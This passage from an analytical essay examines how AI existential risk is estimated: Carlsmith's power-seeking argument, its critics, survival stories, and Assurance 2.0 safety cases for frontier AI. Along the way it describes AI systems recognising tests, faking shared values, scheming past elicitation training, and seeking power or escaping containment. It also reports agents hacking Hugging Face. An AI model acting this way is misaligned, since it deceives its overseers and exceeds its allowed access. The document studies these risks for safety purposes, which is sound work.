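- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeed, they permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires the third claim, but the theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

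He also shows how much the result depends on how we describe the choice. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a region the agent can never leave, made up of many harmless states such as counting one sheep or another. If Dreamland has four states and the room still has two, a Dreamland state has the highest reward in two-thirds of the possible orders. By the same counting argument, most agents would now choose Dreamland. If that seems absurd because any sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being shut down, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents will do. If it doesn't, developers can make their systems safe by offering them Dreamland.

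We can predict what a trained system will probably do from a count of reward assignments only if training is about equally likely to produce any of them, but developers choose rewards deliberately. The principle of indifference had the same problem in the urn example. In another of Thorstad's examples, someone can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these four acts make an act other than helping the best choice, but this is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to hurt her.

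An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares has a similar weakness. Their agent takes resources from regions of the universe that it values little and uses them in regions that it values more. That is bad for us if the agent places little value on the region where humans live. If its designers have made it value that region highly, as Thorstad would expect, it moves resources towards us instead.

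Thorstad's objections are nearly all undercutting defeaters, not rebutting ones, and some of his remedies assume what is in dispute. For example, he suggests that designers could have a system ignore any act that humans would probably judge catastrophic. This works only if the trained system follows the rule, and Carlsmith supports premise 3 by doubting that developers can directly control what their systems pursue. Carlsmith's argument does not rely on models of maximisation, and Thorstad mentions it as one of the less formal arguments that might do better than the theorems. Readers who based their credence in premise 3 on the theorems should lower it, but those who based it on Carlsmith's argument may have little reason to change it.

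### Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more confident of catastrophe than Carlsmith. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build a superintelligence, a system much more capable than humanity. Their claim is conditional, so it isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, which allows for a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070. His 2021 figures imply a risk of about 8% if somebody can. The gap is still very large, even though a superintelligence would be more powerful than an APS system has to be.

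The strongest version of the argument does not depend on any particular story about how the disaster would happen. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system behaves well, but they neither choose nor understand the goals that result. Evolution similarly selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception. Once a system is powerful enough to have options it never had in training, its goals will differ from what its developers wanted. Very few goals are best achieved in a world that still has people in it, and people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. They would also have no chance to learn from the mistake. A beginner who plays chess against a champion can safely predict the result without being able to predict the champion's moves. Finding a flaw in one takeover scenario therefore does little to weaken the argument.

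Grace had challenged a central step of this argument three years earlier. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component can ruin the outcome. An AI system that valued everything we value except novelty might repeat one perfect moment for ever. Grace replied that human faces are fragile by the same reasoning, since a face without a nose looks wrong. Yet AI systems trained on photographs produce convincing faces and almost never leave out the nose. People may leave out a component when they write down human values from memory, whereas a system that learns from many examples may make only small errors.

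This is a good reply to the claim that small errors are fatal, but the analogy has a limit. We can see whether a generated face has a nose, but we have to infer a system's values from its behaviour. Grace makes an exception for systems that understand their situation and pretend to share our values, because their real values could be almost anything. Her reply is therefore about as strong as our ability to detect such pretence. Bengio and colleagues find that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which gives us some reason to worry that we would miss it, but not to be nearly certain that we would.

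Near-certainty about the conclusion also requires near-certainty about each step. If each of three steps has a credence of 0.90 given the ones before, the conclusion has a credence of only 0.73. To reach 0.95, the three must average about 0.98. Yudkowsky would reply that some claims deserve credences that high, and that our reluctance to assign them distorts estimates like Carlsmith's.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

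Yudkowsky calls this distortion the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone divides an event into many stages, gives each stage a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities, and concludes that the event is unlikely. Three mistakes can produce the low probability.

The first is a reluctance to give extreme values. In conversation, people might call a claim "probably true" whether they gave it 0.6 or 0.9. But six stages at 0.6 each give 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, while six at 0.9 give 53%, about eleven times as much. Someone who never gives a stage more than 0.8 cannot give a six-stage event more than 26%, whatever the evidence.

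Another mistake is to multiply probabilities that ignore the earlier stages. Suppose there is an even chance that we live in a dangerous world, where each of the six stages has a probability of 0.9, or in a forgiving one, where each has a probability of 0.3. Before we know which, every stage has a probability of 0.6, and multiplying gives 4.7%. But the probability that all six happen is:

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.266

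The correct answer is therefore about 27%. Each stage that happens is evidence that we live in the dangerous world, which makes the next stage more likely, so the right probabilities to multiply are about 0.60, 0.75, 0.84, 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90.

The third mistake is to include stages that are not necessary for the event. If a catastrophe could happen without strong incentives to build APS systems, multiplying by the probability of strong incentives leaves out some of the risk.

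None of this makes multiplication itself unreliable. The chain rule of probability is exact:

P(A1 and A2 and ... and An) = P(A1) × P(A2 | A1) × ... × P(An | A1 and ... and An−1)

Carlsmith's credences are conditional, so if they are right, their product is too. For example, he explains that his credence in premise 4 rises a lot once he assumes that premises 2 and 3 are true. Thorstad omits the conditions when restating the argument, so multiplying Carlsmith's numbers would be a mistake in that version. Carlsmith also allows for unnecessary stages by treating the product as a lower bound, and he points out that some events do require many things to happen.

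People may not be able to reason conditionally well enough to estimate premise 5. They have to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, despite any earlier warnings. In that world, institutions have probably proved worse at responding than we now expect. A reader who imagines today's institutions facing the problem for the first time will assign premise 5 too low a probability.

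Carlsmith checked his estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again. He also rewrote it in terms of how things could go well, which gave about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. He admits that he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises, which makes these checks weaker than they look. A better check would be to have different people estimate each version without seeing each other's answers.

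*Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* objects that Carlsmith asks what has to happen for a catastrophe to occur, and suggests asking instead what it would take to make catastrophe extremely unlikely. That may require several achievements, such as finding a reliable way to align AI systems and persuading every developer to use it. If safety needed six achievements, each with a probability of 0.6, the same arithmetic would give it a probability of 4.7%. Reluctance to assign high probabilities to the steps would then make safety look improbable, as it did catastrophe in Carlsmith's framing.

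Arguments that list many separate routes to an outcome can lead to the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Suppose a pessimist thinks of ten independent ways in which AI could destroy humanity and gives each 5%, because anything lower feels overconfident. The probability that at least one happens is then 40%. If the right figure for each was 0.5%, it is only 4.9%. Routes may also overlap, so that adding them up counts some disasters twice. A long list of routes therefore deserves as much suspicion as a long list of stages, and in both cases a reader can ask whether the author would have given the same overall probability without the list.

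### Survival stories and the dependence between them

Cappelen and colleagues instead estimate the risk by considering how humanity could survive. They describe four survival stories (technical limits, a research ban, alignment and oversight), all of which must fail for humanity to be destroyed. They estimate the probability that the first story fails, multiply it by the probability that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each story has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

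This doesn't confirm Carlsmith's 5%. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, whereas he stops at 2070, and they don't count a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people free to run their own lives. The 50% figures are also only illustrative. If each story has a 90% chance of success, the risk is one in ten thousand, but if each has a 10% chance, it is 66%.

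"AI Survival Stories" concludes that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in the survival stories to rule out any significant risk. That depends on what counts as significant. An optimist can bring the risk down to 1% by giving each of the four stories a 68% chance of coming true if the earlier ones fail, which isn't an extreme view.

The long time frame matters most for oversight. Cappelen and colleagues argue that every safety measure has a weak point, such as a human supervisor who can make mistakes, and that small risks add up. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to 63% over a thousand years. They expect new abilities to get ahead of safety from time to time, even though AI might help to make AI safer, and enough of these dangerous periods would eventually be fatal. The conclusion depends heavily on the risk not falling permanently. If it began at 0.1% a year and halved every century,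 the total risk would never exceed about 18%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but doubts that the stories are independent enough for anyone to give each an even chance. People will probably have to use AI to oversee AI, and this works only if the AI doing the overseeing has acceptable goals. Suppose that half the probability of successful oversight comes from methods of this kind. Once we assume that alignment has failed, they are no longer available, so the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%. The risk of destruction becomes:

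0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

That is a 50% increase (Grossi says a third). If another third of the successful methods depended on a research ban, leaving only a third that depended on neither, the risk would be 10.4%. Grossi is right that an even chance for each story is a poor default when the stories share causes. But his own figures are no firmer, because they depend on dividing the oversight methods into two or three equally likely kinds, and a different division would give different figures. He acknowledges that this use of the principle of indifference is controversial.

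Efforts to make one story come true can also affect the others. In Grossi's example, governments try and fail to ban research on powerful AI, and somebody builds it after years in which safety research had little money. The attempted ban has made oversight less likely to succeed. Cappelen and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Without that disaster there is no ban, and a later system that can get around the technology destroys humanity. An estimate made by multiplying four numbers accounts for such effects only if whoever chose the numbers had already considered them.

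Grossi's second objection distinguishes risk, where we know the odds, from uncertainty, where we don't. The four stories may not be the only ways to survive. Adding a fifth category for stories nobody has thought of, and giving it an even chance, would halve the risk to 3.1%. If that category contained four separate stories, each with an even chance, the risk would be 0.39%. Since we cannot know what it contains, Grossi concludes that we probably cannot give the risk a number or even a range. We can only say what the risk would be under some assumption about the missing stories.

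This goes too far if it means that no estimate is better than any other. Leaving out the extra category amounts to giving it no chance at all, as with the unknown testing faults in the last section, and few people would think each unimagined story as likely to succeed as a coin toss. But the objection does show in which direction the estimate is likely to be wrong. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, argues that their method may overestimate the risk by overlooking ways to survive, especially in a world with many superhuman AI systems. (They do mention that rival systems might hold one another in check, but only as a special case of oversight.)

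Carlsmith's method, by contrast, tends to underestimate the risk, because it leaves out any catastrophe he hasn't thought of. If both methods used the same definitions and dates, and their conditional probabilities were right, his answer would be a lower bound on the risk and the other method's would be an upper bound. The gap between the two would show how much depends on possibilities missing from the lists.

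### Replacing single numbers with distributions or a causal model

Carlsmith warns readers not to put much weight on his figures. When he used high estimates for all six premises, the probability of catastrophe came to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He also suspected that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and that talking mostly to people who worry about AI had influenced him. He tried to adjust for both, but only roughly.

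One way to show this instability is to replace each premise's single probability with a range and repeatedly draw random values from the ranges. When Carlsmith tried this, the results were less spread out than when he set every premise high or every premise low, because random draws rarely put all six at the same extreme. He added that the method missed some correlations between the premises.

Suppose each of the six stages in the earlier example, instead of having a probability of 0.6, is equally likely to have a probability of 0.3 or 0.9, independently of the others. The product then ranges from 0.07% to 53%. Its average is still 4.7%, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Its median is only 2.0%, because a few high results pull up the average. For someone deciding what to do now, the probability of the catastrophe is the average, so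 reporting the median would make the catastrophe look less than half as likely as it is on these assumptions.

If the ranges are independent, they show how uncertain the estimate is without changing it. If the stages' probabilities rise and fall together, as in the example of the dangerous and forgiving worlds, the average increases from 4.7% to 27%. The main danger in replacing numbers with distributions is treating the distributions as independent because that is easiest to program.

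A causal model makes the shared causes explicit. One of them in Carlsmith's argument is how fast AI improves, because rapid progress leaves less time to learn from early failures and to regain control. Suppose, for illustration, that rapid and gradual progress are equally likely, that speed does not affect the first three premises or the last, and that the other two have these probabilities:

| | Rapid progress | Gradual progress | Average |
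|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 4: a trillion dollars of damage | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Premise 5: permanent disempowerment, given premise 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Total risk | 9.5% | 2.0% | 5.7% |

Multiplying the averages would give Carlsmith's 5.1%, but the correct total is 5.7%, because trillion-dollar damage is more likely in the scenario where it is also harder to contain. This difference is small, and the model is more useful for separating a scenario with a 9.5% risk from one with a 2.0% risk. Two people who disagree about the total can then find out whether they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what would happen if it improved quickly, and evidence about the speed of progress has a definite effect on the estimate.

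A bigger model would need many more numbers of this kind, most of them guesses, and modellers would still have to decide which causes to include. Feedback is especially hard to represent. If a high estimate of the risk leads governments to act, the estimate changes the risk itself, so the model has to represent events step by step over time. Even the small table depends on the assumption that the speed of progress doesn't affect premise 3. This is doubtful, since rapid progress would also give researchers less time to learn how to align APS systems. If rapid progress raised premise 3 to 0.50 and gradual progress lowered it to 0.30, the average would still be 0.40, but the total risk would rise to 6.7%.

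## Safety cases for AI systems

Carlsmith's argument that AI is dangerous has six premises, but a developer's argument that a system is safe may need hundreds. Other industries use safety cases to organise such arguments. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers now also write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

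### Claims, arguments, evidence and side-claims

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, arguments connect it to narrower claims below, and evidence such as test results supports the narrowest claims. Side-claims state what else has to be true for a step in the tree to work. The release example fits this pattern:

| Part of the safety case | Release example |
|---|---|
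| Main claim | Releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk through X. |
| Side-claim | If the model lacks X, releasing it poses no unacceptable risk through X (premise 3). |
| Narrower claim | The model lacks X. |
| Side-claim | If the model had X, it would have passed at least one task (premise 2). |
| Evidence | The log shows that the model failed every task (premise 1). |

This is an inability argument, which is an argument that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies a larger inability argument about cyberattacks, from a template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues (2024). The template's main claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it: the system would not make conventional cyberattacks any more dangerous in a realistic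 setting, even without safeguards, and it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

Nobody can test a system for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release. Barrett and colleagues fill in this part with invented details. They suppose that the developer can detect a novel kind of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days, because:

- monitoring detects every novel attack within one day;
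- the developer revises the safety case within five days of detecting the attack;
- the developer takes the system offline within one day of the main claim becoming false.

These periods add up to seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the one before it ends. Adding this as a side-claim makes the step valid. It also gives reviewers something specific to question, such as what would happen if the attack came during a holiday.

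Another step goes from the premise that no novel attack so far has caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection to the conclusion that a novel attack using AI will not cause more than that in seven days. Safety engineers call this a substitution because it replaces something they want to know with something they can measure. The side-claim has to justify this step even though AI might make attacks faster and the historical figure leaves out any damage done before detection. Barrett and colleagues do not present their example as a strong argument, and they point out that it considers only financial harm.

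### Valid steps and weighed evidence

Barrett and colleagues assess this argument using Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer first builds a positive case for the main claim. Then, in the negative case, people look for defeaters and try to resolve them. Finally, somebody decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby call a successful result "indefeasible", meaning that its authors are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision, though new information could still prove them wrong.

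In the positive case, every step above the evidence should be deductively valid. To make mistakes less likely, Bloomfield and Rushby use only modus ponens and conjunction introduction, which lets us infer "A and B" from A and B separately. In the seven-day argument, we use conjunction introduction to combine the claims about detection, revision and shutdown, then use modus ponens to infer the conclusion from the combined claim and the side-claim.

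The step from the evidence to the lowest claims is not deductive. A successful shutdown drill supports the claim that the developer would take the system offline within a day, but executives may hesitate when a real shutdown would cost them money. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer weighs the evidence and, if it is strong enough, treats the claim as true in the rest of the argument.

Safety engineers call a case sound if its deductive steps are valid and its other steps reach a chosen threshold of credibility. This definition is looser than the logician's, so a case can be sound in the engineers' sense even if its main claim is false.

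Treating each claim in a long safety case as true once its support passes a threshold can lead to the lottery paradox, because every claim may pass even though the claims are unlikely to all be true.

A high credence in a claim does not show that the evidence for it is weighty, because the credence may have been high already. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore compare the credence in a claim C before and after the evidence E. Two of the measures they discuss are named after John Maynard Keynes and Ellery Eells:

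Keynes(C, E) = log[P(C | E) / P(C)]

Eells(C, E) = P(C | E) − P(C)

In the release example, the failed tests raised the developer's credence that the model lacks X from 0.70 to 0.959. The Keynes measure is 0.31 (using natural logarithms) and the Eells measure is 0.26. Suppose a colleague was already 95% sure. The same tests raise her credence to 0.995, but the Keynes measure is only 0.05 and the Eells measure 0.04. Reviewers can tell from low values like these that her confidence comes mostly from what she believed beforehand. The low values don't show that the tests were poor, since the likelihood ratio is 10 in both cases. A safety case should therefore report the likelihood ratio as well.

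For a second piece of evidence, there is a related formula:

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

A second piece of evidence supports a claim most when it would be improbable given the first piece alone, but probable if the claim is also true. In the section on Bayesian inference, each reassuring test result was three times as probable if the model lacked X. The first result raises the developer's credence that the model lacks X from 0.70 to 0.875. If the tests are independent given whether the model has X, she then has a 92% expectation of a second reassuring result, which would raise her credence to 0.955. If the tests instead share a weakness, so that there is a 0.2 chance that a model with X would see through both, she has a 96% expectation of the second result, which would raise her credence only to 0.913, about half the increase from independent tests.

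Bloomfield and Rushby do not say how weighty evidence has to be. Barrett and colleagues suggest that this is because the answer depends on the system and the stakes. That is reasonable, but the developer should then set the threshold before seeing the results. Otherwise, she could choose one that her evidence happens to meet.

### Searching for defeaters

Developers usually want their safety case to succeed, and this can bias them without their noticing. They may, for example, test a model on tasks that are unlikely to bring out the dangerous ability. Barrett and colleagues recommend dividing the work as a court does. The developers argue for safety as well as they can, then colleagues who didn't write the argument look for flaws in it, followed by outside reviewers. These challengers can offset the developers' bias only if they have enough skill, time and access.

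The team can also imagine that its case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was. Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist of common problems, including circular reasoning and words that change their meaning. For example, an evaluation meant to show that a model lacks an ability might have been designed by people who assumed that AI systems lack it. The word "uplift", the extra help a system gives attackers, might mean one thing near the top of the tree and something less demanding further down.

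The seven-day argument has two defeaters. Some novel attacks went undetected for many weeks, which is a reason to doubt that monitoring would detect every attack within a day. There is also evidence that decision-makers ignore shutdown procedures when under pressure to keep a system online, which is a reason to doubt the side-claim that the shutdown drill represented real conditions.

In Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved defeater is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it. Suppose that investigators confirm the defeater about shutdowns. The claim that the drill was representative loses its support, followed by the claim that the developer would take the system offline within a day, the seven-day claim, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, and finally the main claim. A doubt about how executives behave can therefore leave the whole case unsupported,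 however good the evidence about the model is.

A claim left unsupported by a defeater may still be true, though Bloomfield and Rushby separately treat defeaters that, if confirmed, show the claim is false. To restore support, the developer has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or reduce it to a minor doubt that someone can accept. If investigators can neither confirm nor refute the defeater, the claim remains unsupported.

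In the release example, the log removes the support for premise 2 and for both claims above it until the engineer explains it. A claim can also seem well supported because nobody has challenged it, as in Dung's procedure, so Assurance 2.0 makes the search for defeaters a separate stage.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should only restore the original confidence or increase it. The Bayesian calculation suggests that this depends on how seriously the developer took the doubt beforehand. In the original example, she had not considered that the model might recognise the tests, and she ended up less confident than she began. If she had instead started with a 0.3 probability that a model with X would recognise them, and her investigation had lowered this to 0.1, her credence in X would have fallen from 12.7% to 7.2%, making her more confident that the model was safe.

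### Accepting or refusing residual doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby sort the remaining doubts into three kinds: doubts about whether the reasoning is fully deductive, about the evidence, and about whether a valid step suits the context. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding doubts about outside circumstances the developer can't control. For each doubt, somebody has to judge how likely it is to lead to harm and how bad the harm would be, then accept or refuse the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that the evaluator explain the overall judgement in a signed statement that lists the doubts explored and the evidence that would prove the case wrong.

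Only minor doubts should remain at this stage. To try out the method, Barrett and colleagues assume that monitoring would eventually detect every novel attack but might sometimes take more than a day. They treat this possible delay as a residual doubt and, following Bloomfield and Rushby, leave it out when weighing the evidence.

The example shows how accepting a doubt can go wrong. The claim was that monitoring detects attacks *within one day*. If we ignore possible delays, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that monitoring detects attacks eventually, which doesn't establish the seven-day limit. The developer would do better to claim a longer detection time and check whether the rest of the argument still works.

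Barrett and colleagues point out that accepting the doubt about delays requires estimating how much harm a novel attack could do before anyone detects it. But the safety case relied on monitoring because nobody could assess novel attacks in advance. They suggest placing more emphasis on resilience, which would require an argument that people could withstand and recover from an attack even if they had not foreseen it.

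The developer in the release example also has a residual doubt, because a model with X might have recognised the tests without leaving a trace. No specific evidence supports this doubt, but it is not minor, because it keeps her credence below the 0.90 that her company requires. Her safety case can therefore fall short of the standard for release even if it has no open defeaters.

### Calculating confidence in the main claim

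In Assurance 2.0, people can attach probabilities to a safety case once they have judged it valid and sound. They work upwards from the lowest claims, using one of two methods. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the claims' uncertainties, as in Adams and Levine's theorem, to give a lower bound on the probability of the claim they support. The product method multiplies the claims' probabilities and assumes that the claims are independent.

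For the seven-day argument, Barrett and colleagues use illustrative credences of 0.6 for detection, 0.9 for revision and 0.8 for shutdown. If we treat the side-claims as certain, the two methods give:

Product: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43

Sum of doubts: 1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.30

The side-claims in their example are uncertain, however. Those connecting the evidence to the claims about detection, revision and shutdown have credences of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and the side-claim that there are no delays between the activities has a credence of 0.8. Including these lowers the product to 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the other method guarantees no minimum credence above zero.

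The probability that at least one claim is false equals the sum of the doubts when no two of the claims can be false together. The paper wrongly says that this equality holds when the claims are mutually independent. If the claims are independent and the side-claims are certain, the probability is 1 − 0.43 = 0.57, whereas the doubts add up to 0.70. The paper also lists independence as an assumption of the lower bound of 0.30, but that bound holds however the claims are related. A critic therefore can't dismiss it on the grounds that the claims have common causes.

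The critic could dismiss the 0.43 on those grounds. As Barrett and colleagues point out, the same staff and budget may be responsible for monitoring, revision and shutdown. If so, the three claims will tend to be true or false together, and the probability that all of them are true may be higher than the product, 0.43, though it can't exceed 0.60, the credence in the least certain claim. Common causes have the opposite effect on backup safeguards, which become less reliable because they tend to fail together.

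Both methods also leave out cases where the conclusion is true even though one of the narrower claims is false. For example, if detection takes two days but revision takes only three, the developer can still take the system offline within seven days. The credence in the seven-day claim may therefore be higher than the credence that all the narrower claims are true.

Even so, a long argument needs very high credence in each of its parts. The seven-day argument has seven components, counting the side-claims. Barrett and colleagues find that an overall confidence of 95% requires a credence of about 99.3% in each component if all seven are equal. Summing the doubts allows each component an uncertainty of at most 0.05/7, or about 0.7%. The product method gives almost the same answer, because the seventh root of 0.95 is 0.9927.

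The paper expresses doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% for a claim about how executives will behave in an emergency. The fragment is also only a small part of a full safety case. With 100 components at 99.3% each, the product is about 0.50 and the guaranteed minimum is 0.30. To reach 95% overall, each component would need about 99.95%.

These methods also seem to penalize thorough work, since every added claim with any doubt lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby let evaluators raise the total by hand to compensate. But as with Carlsmith's premises, if splitting a claim lowers the total, the evaluators' credences in the whole claim and in its parts are inconsistent, and they should correct those credences before adjusting the total.

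A different argument can raise the total without such adjustments. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer could monitor dark-web chat groups and threat reports shared between companies. Suppose each source alone has a 0.6 chance of being good enough to detect every novel attack within a day. If these chances are independent, at least one source is good enough with probability 0.84, and the product for the seven-day claim rises from 0.43 to 0.60, treating the side-claims as certain. If the two sources tend to miss the same attacks, the second may add almost nothing.

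The developer can also change the main claim from "deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk" to "the probability of more than $1 billion of damage is no higher than 1%". The 1% is part of the claim and is separate from her credence that the claim is true. A weaker claim like this may be easier to support. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this approach when the goal is to estimate a system's risk, because the argument can then directly address what makes harm more or less likely.

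### Asking language models for the missing numbers

Someone still has to supply the credences at the bottom of the tree. Barrett and colleagues tried the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They had no human experts available, so they assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst to 50 copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini and ran up to five rounds of estimates.

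On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, this panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters: its probabilities were closer to how often events actually happened. The panel then estimated probabilities for eight defeaters in Goemans and colleagues' template. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, but only 19% to the other, that models would scheme and so get round the extra training that testers use to bring out hidden abilities. Over ten repeats of the process, the answers typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points.

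The process is fairly repeatable, but that does not make its answers accurate. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes. Good calibration on Metaculus is also limited evidence of accuracy, because those questions have definite answers by a certain date. It is hard to say what a probability of 71% means for a defeater like "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring", one of the eight, which has no such answer. The authors expect human experts to do this work for now, perhaps with help from language models.

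### Should safety cases have numbers at all?

In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway found that supporters of the methods usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical records, and that the methods sometimes gave implausible results. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

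Many safety engineers have similar doubts. In another study that Barrett and colleagues describe, researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen viewed quantitative methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five had no opinion or were unclear. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative information to a single reliable number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks, which represent how the probabilities of different claims depend on one another, and had found that experts could give useful estimates for them. The sample is small, and the practitioners' distrust doesn't prove that the methods fail, but it suggests that a number alone would persuade few of them that a system is safe.

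Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to avoid Graydon and Holloway's criticisms because it applies only to cases that people have already judged valid and sound, and because its estimates are conservative. Checking the argument first helps, since a calculation can make a flawed argument look precise. Conservative estimates are a weaker defence, because a fairly good case and a hopeless one can both get a lower bound of zero, and the product method isn't always conservative. It gives 0.43 for the probability that all the claims in the seven-day argument are true, but the probability would be 0.30 if no two of them could be false together.

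Their better reply is that people should use the numbers mainly to compare arguments and to decide where more work would help. Barrett and colleagues agree. In their example, refuting the defeater about undetected attacks would raise the credence for detection from 0.6 to 0.85, and refuting the one about shutdowns would raise the credence for shutdown from 0.8 to 0.9. With the uncertain side-claims included, the first change raises the overall figure from 0.17 to 0.25, and the second only to 0.20.

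This comparison is more reliable than the figure of 0.17 itself. Under the product method, refuting the defeater about undetected attacks multiplies the total by 0.85/0.6, or about 1.42, and refuting the one about shutdowns multiplies it by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Only errors in these four numbers could change which defeater matters more, because the ratios don't depend on the other credences.

To decide which defeater to investigate first, Barrett and colleagues add the probability that investigators will confirm it to the effect that refuting it would have on overall confidence, then divide by the effort required. With equal weights, the defeater about undetected attacks scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6, or 1.38, and the one about shutdowns scores (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8, or 0.85. But the effects are so small compared with the probabilities that they hardly change the scores. A defeater with a probability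 of 0.9, no effect on confidence and an effort of 0.6 would score 1.5 and rank first. Barrett and colleagues note the difference in scale and recommend checking how the weights change the result. Multiplying the probability by the effect would be simpler and would give a defeater with no effect a score of zero.

### A critique from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that most AI safety cases start too late. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and update it until they retire the system, but AI researchers have mostly tried to justify finished systems by arguing that tests have found nothing wrong with them. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not just because it passed its tests. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this history, a safety case can become "paper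 safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the developer has already built.

They also criticise Goemans and colleagues' template for supporting the claim about novel cyberattacks directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. When Barrett and colleagues wrote out such an argument in their seven-day example, it became clear that the claim depended on how quickly people detect attacks and whether executives obey shutdown procedures.

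According to Feakins and colleagues, AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to their success in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If AI safety cases leave out the methods those industries use, that success is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI. Such an omission undercuts one reason for confidence in AI safety cases, but it doesn't show that they don't work.

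Engineers can often predict how a change to an aircraft engine part will affect its chance of failure. AI developers are still much worse at predicting how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, so a full record of their decisions might show that they were careful without showing that the model is safe. The record would still be useful because it might establish, for example, whether training rewarded deception, which testing the finished model can't do.

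Feakins and colleagues are also right that how an organisation works matters more as its systems become more capable. They criticise a paper by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about organisational culture are relevant only to systems with low capabilities. In the seven-day argument, the evidence that decision-makers ignore shutdown procedures raises a doubt about the organisation, which better test results for the model would not remove.

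Another critic, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead of arguing for a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. This reply answers Greenblatt's objection only if developers record unfavourable evidence as carefully as favourable.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

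OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes starting the argument earlier, by requiring structured safety documentation to continue any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out and training reinforces whatever scores well.) Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

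The Indian Express links the guidelines to recent incidents with AI agents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After such an incident, a developer can hardly argue that its most capable models are unable to break into computer networks. It needs different premises, and the guidelines cover three areas that could supply them: training that makes models behave as intended, containment that keeps them from escaping, and monitoring that detects failures. The guidelines also recommend setting thresholds that would block further progress and tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested. This tracking would give the developer in the release example better evidence for premise 2.

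*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed review process. After the authors finish the safety case, another team member writes a dissent report, identifying flaws in the case and independently assessing the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect immediately.

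This closely resembles Assurance 2.0. The dissent report serves as the negative case, and the senior leaders decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. Under the plan to pause, a serious new doubt is enough to leave the main claim unsupported until somebody resolves it. Giving each leader a veto is stricter than a majority vote, because the least convinced leader decides. However, all of these people work for the company and may share its interest in continuing.

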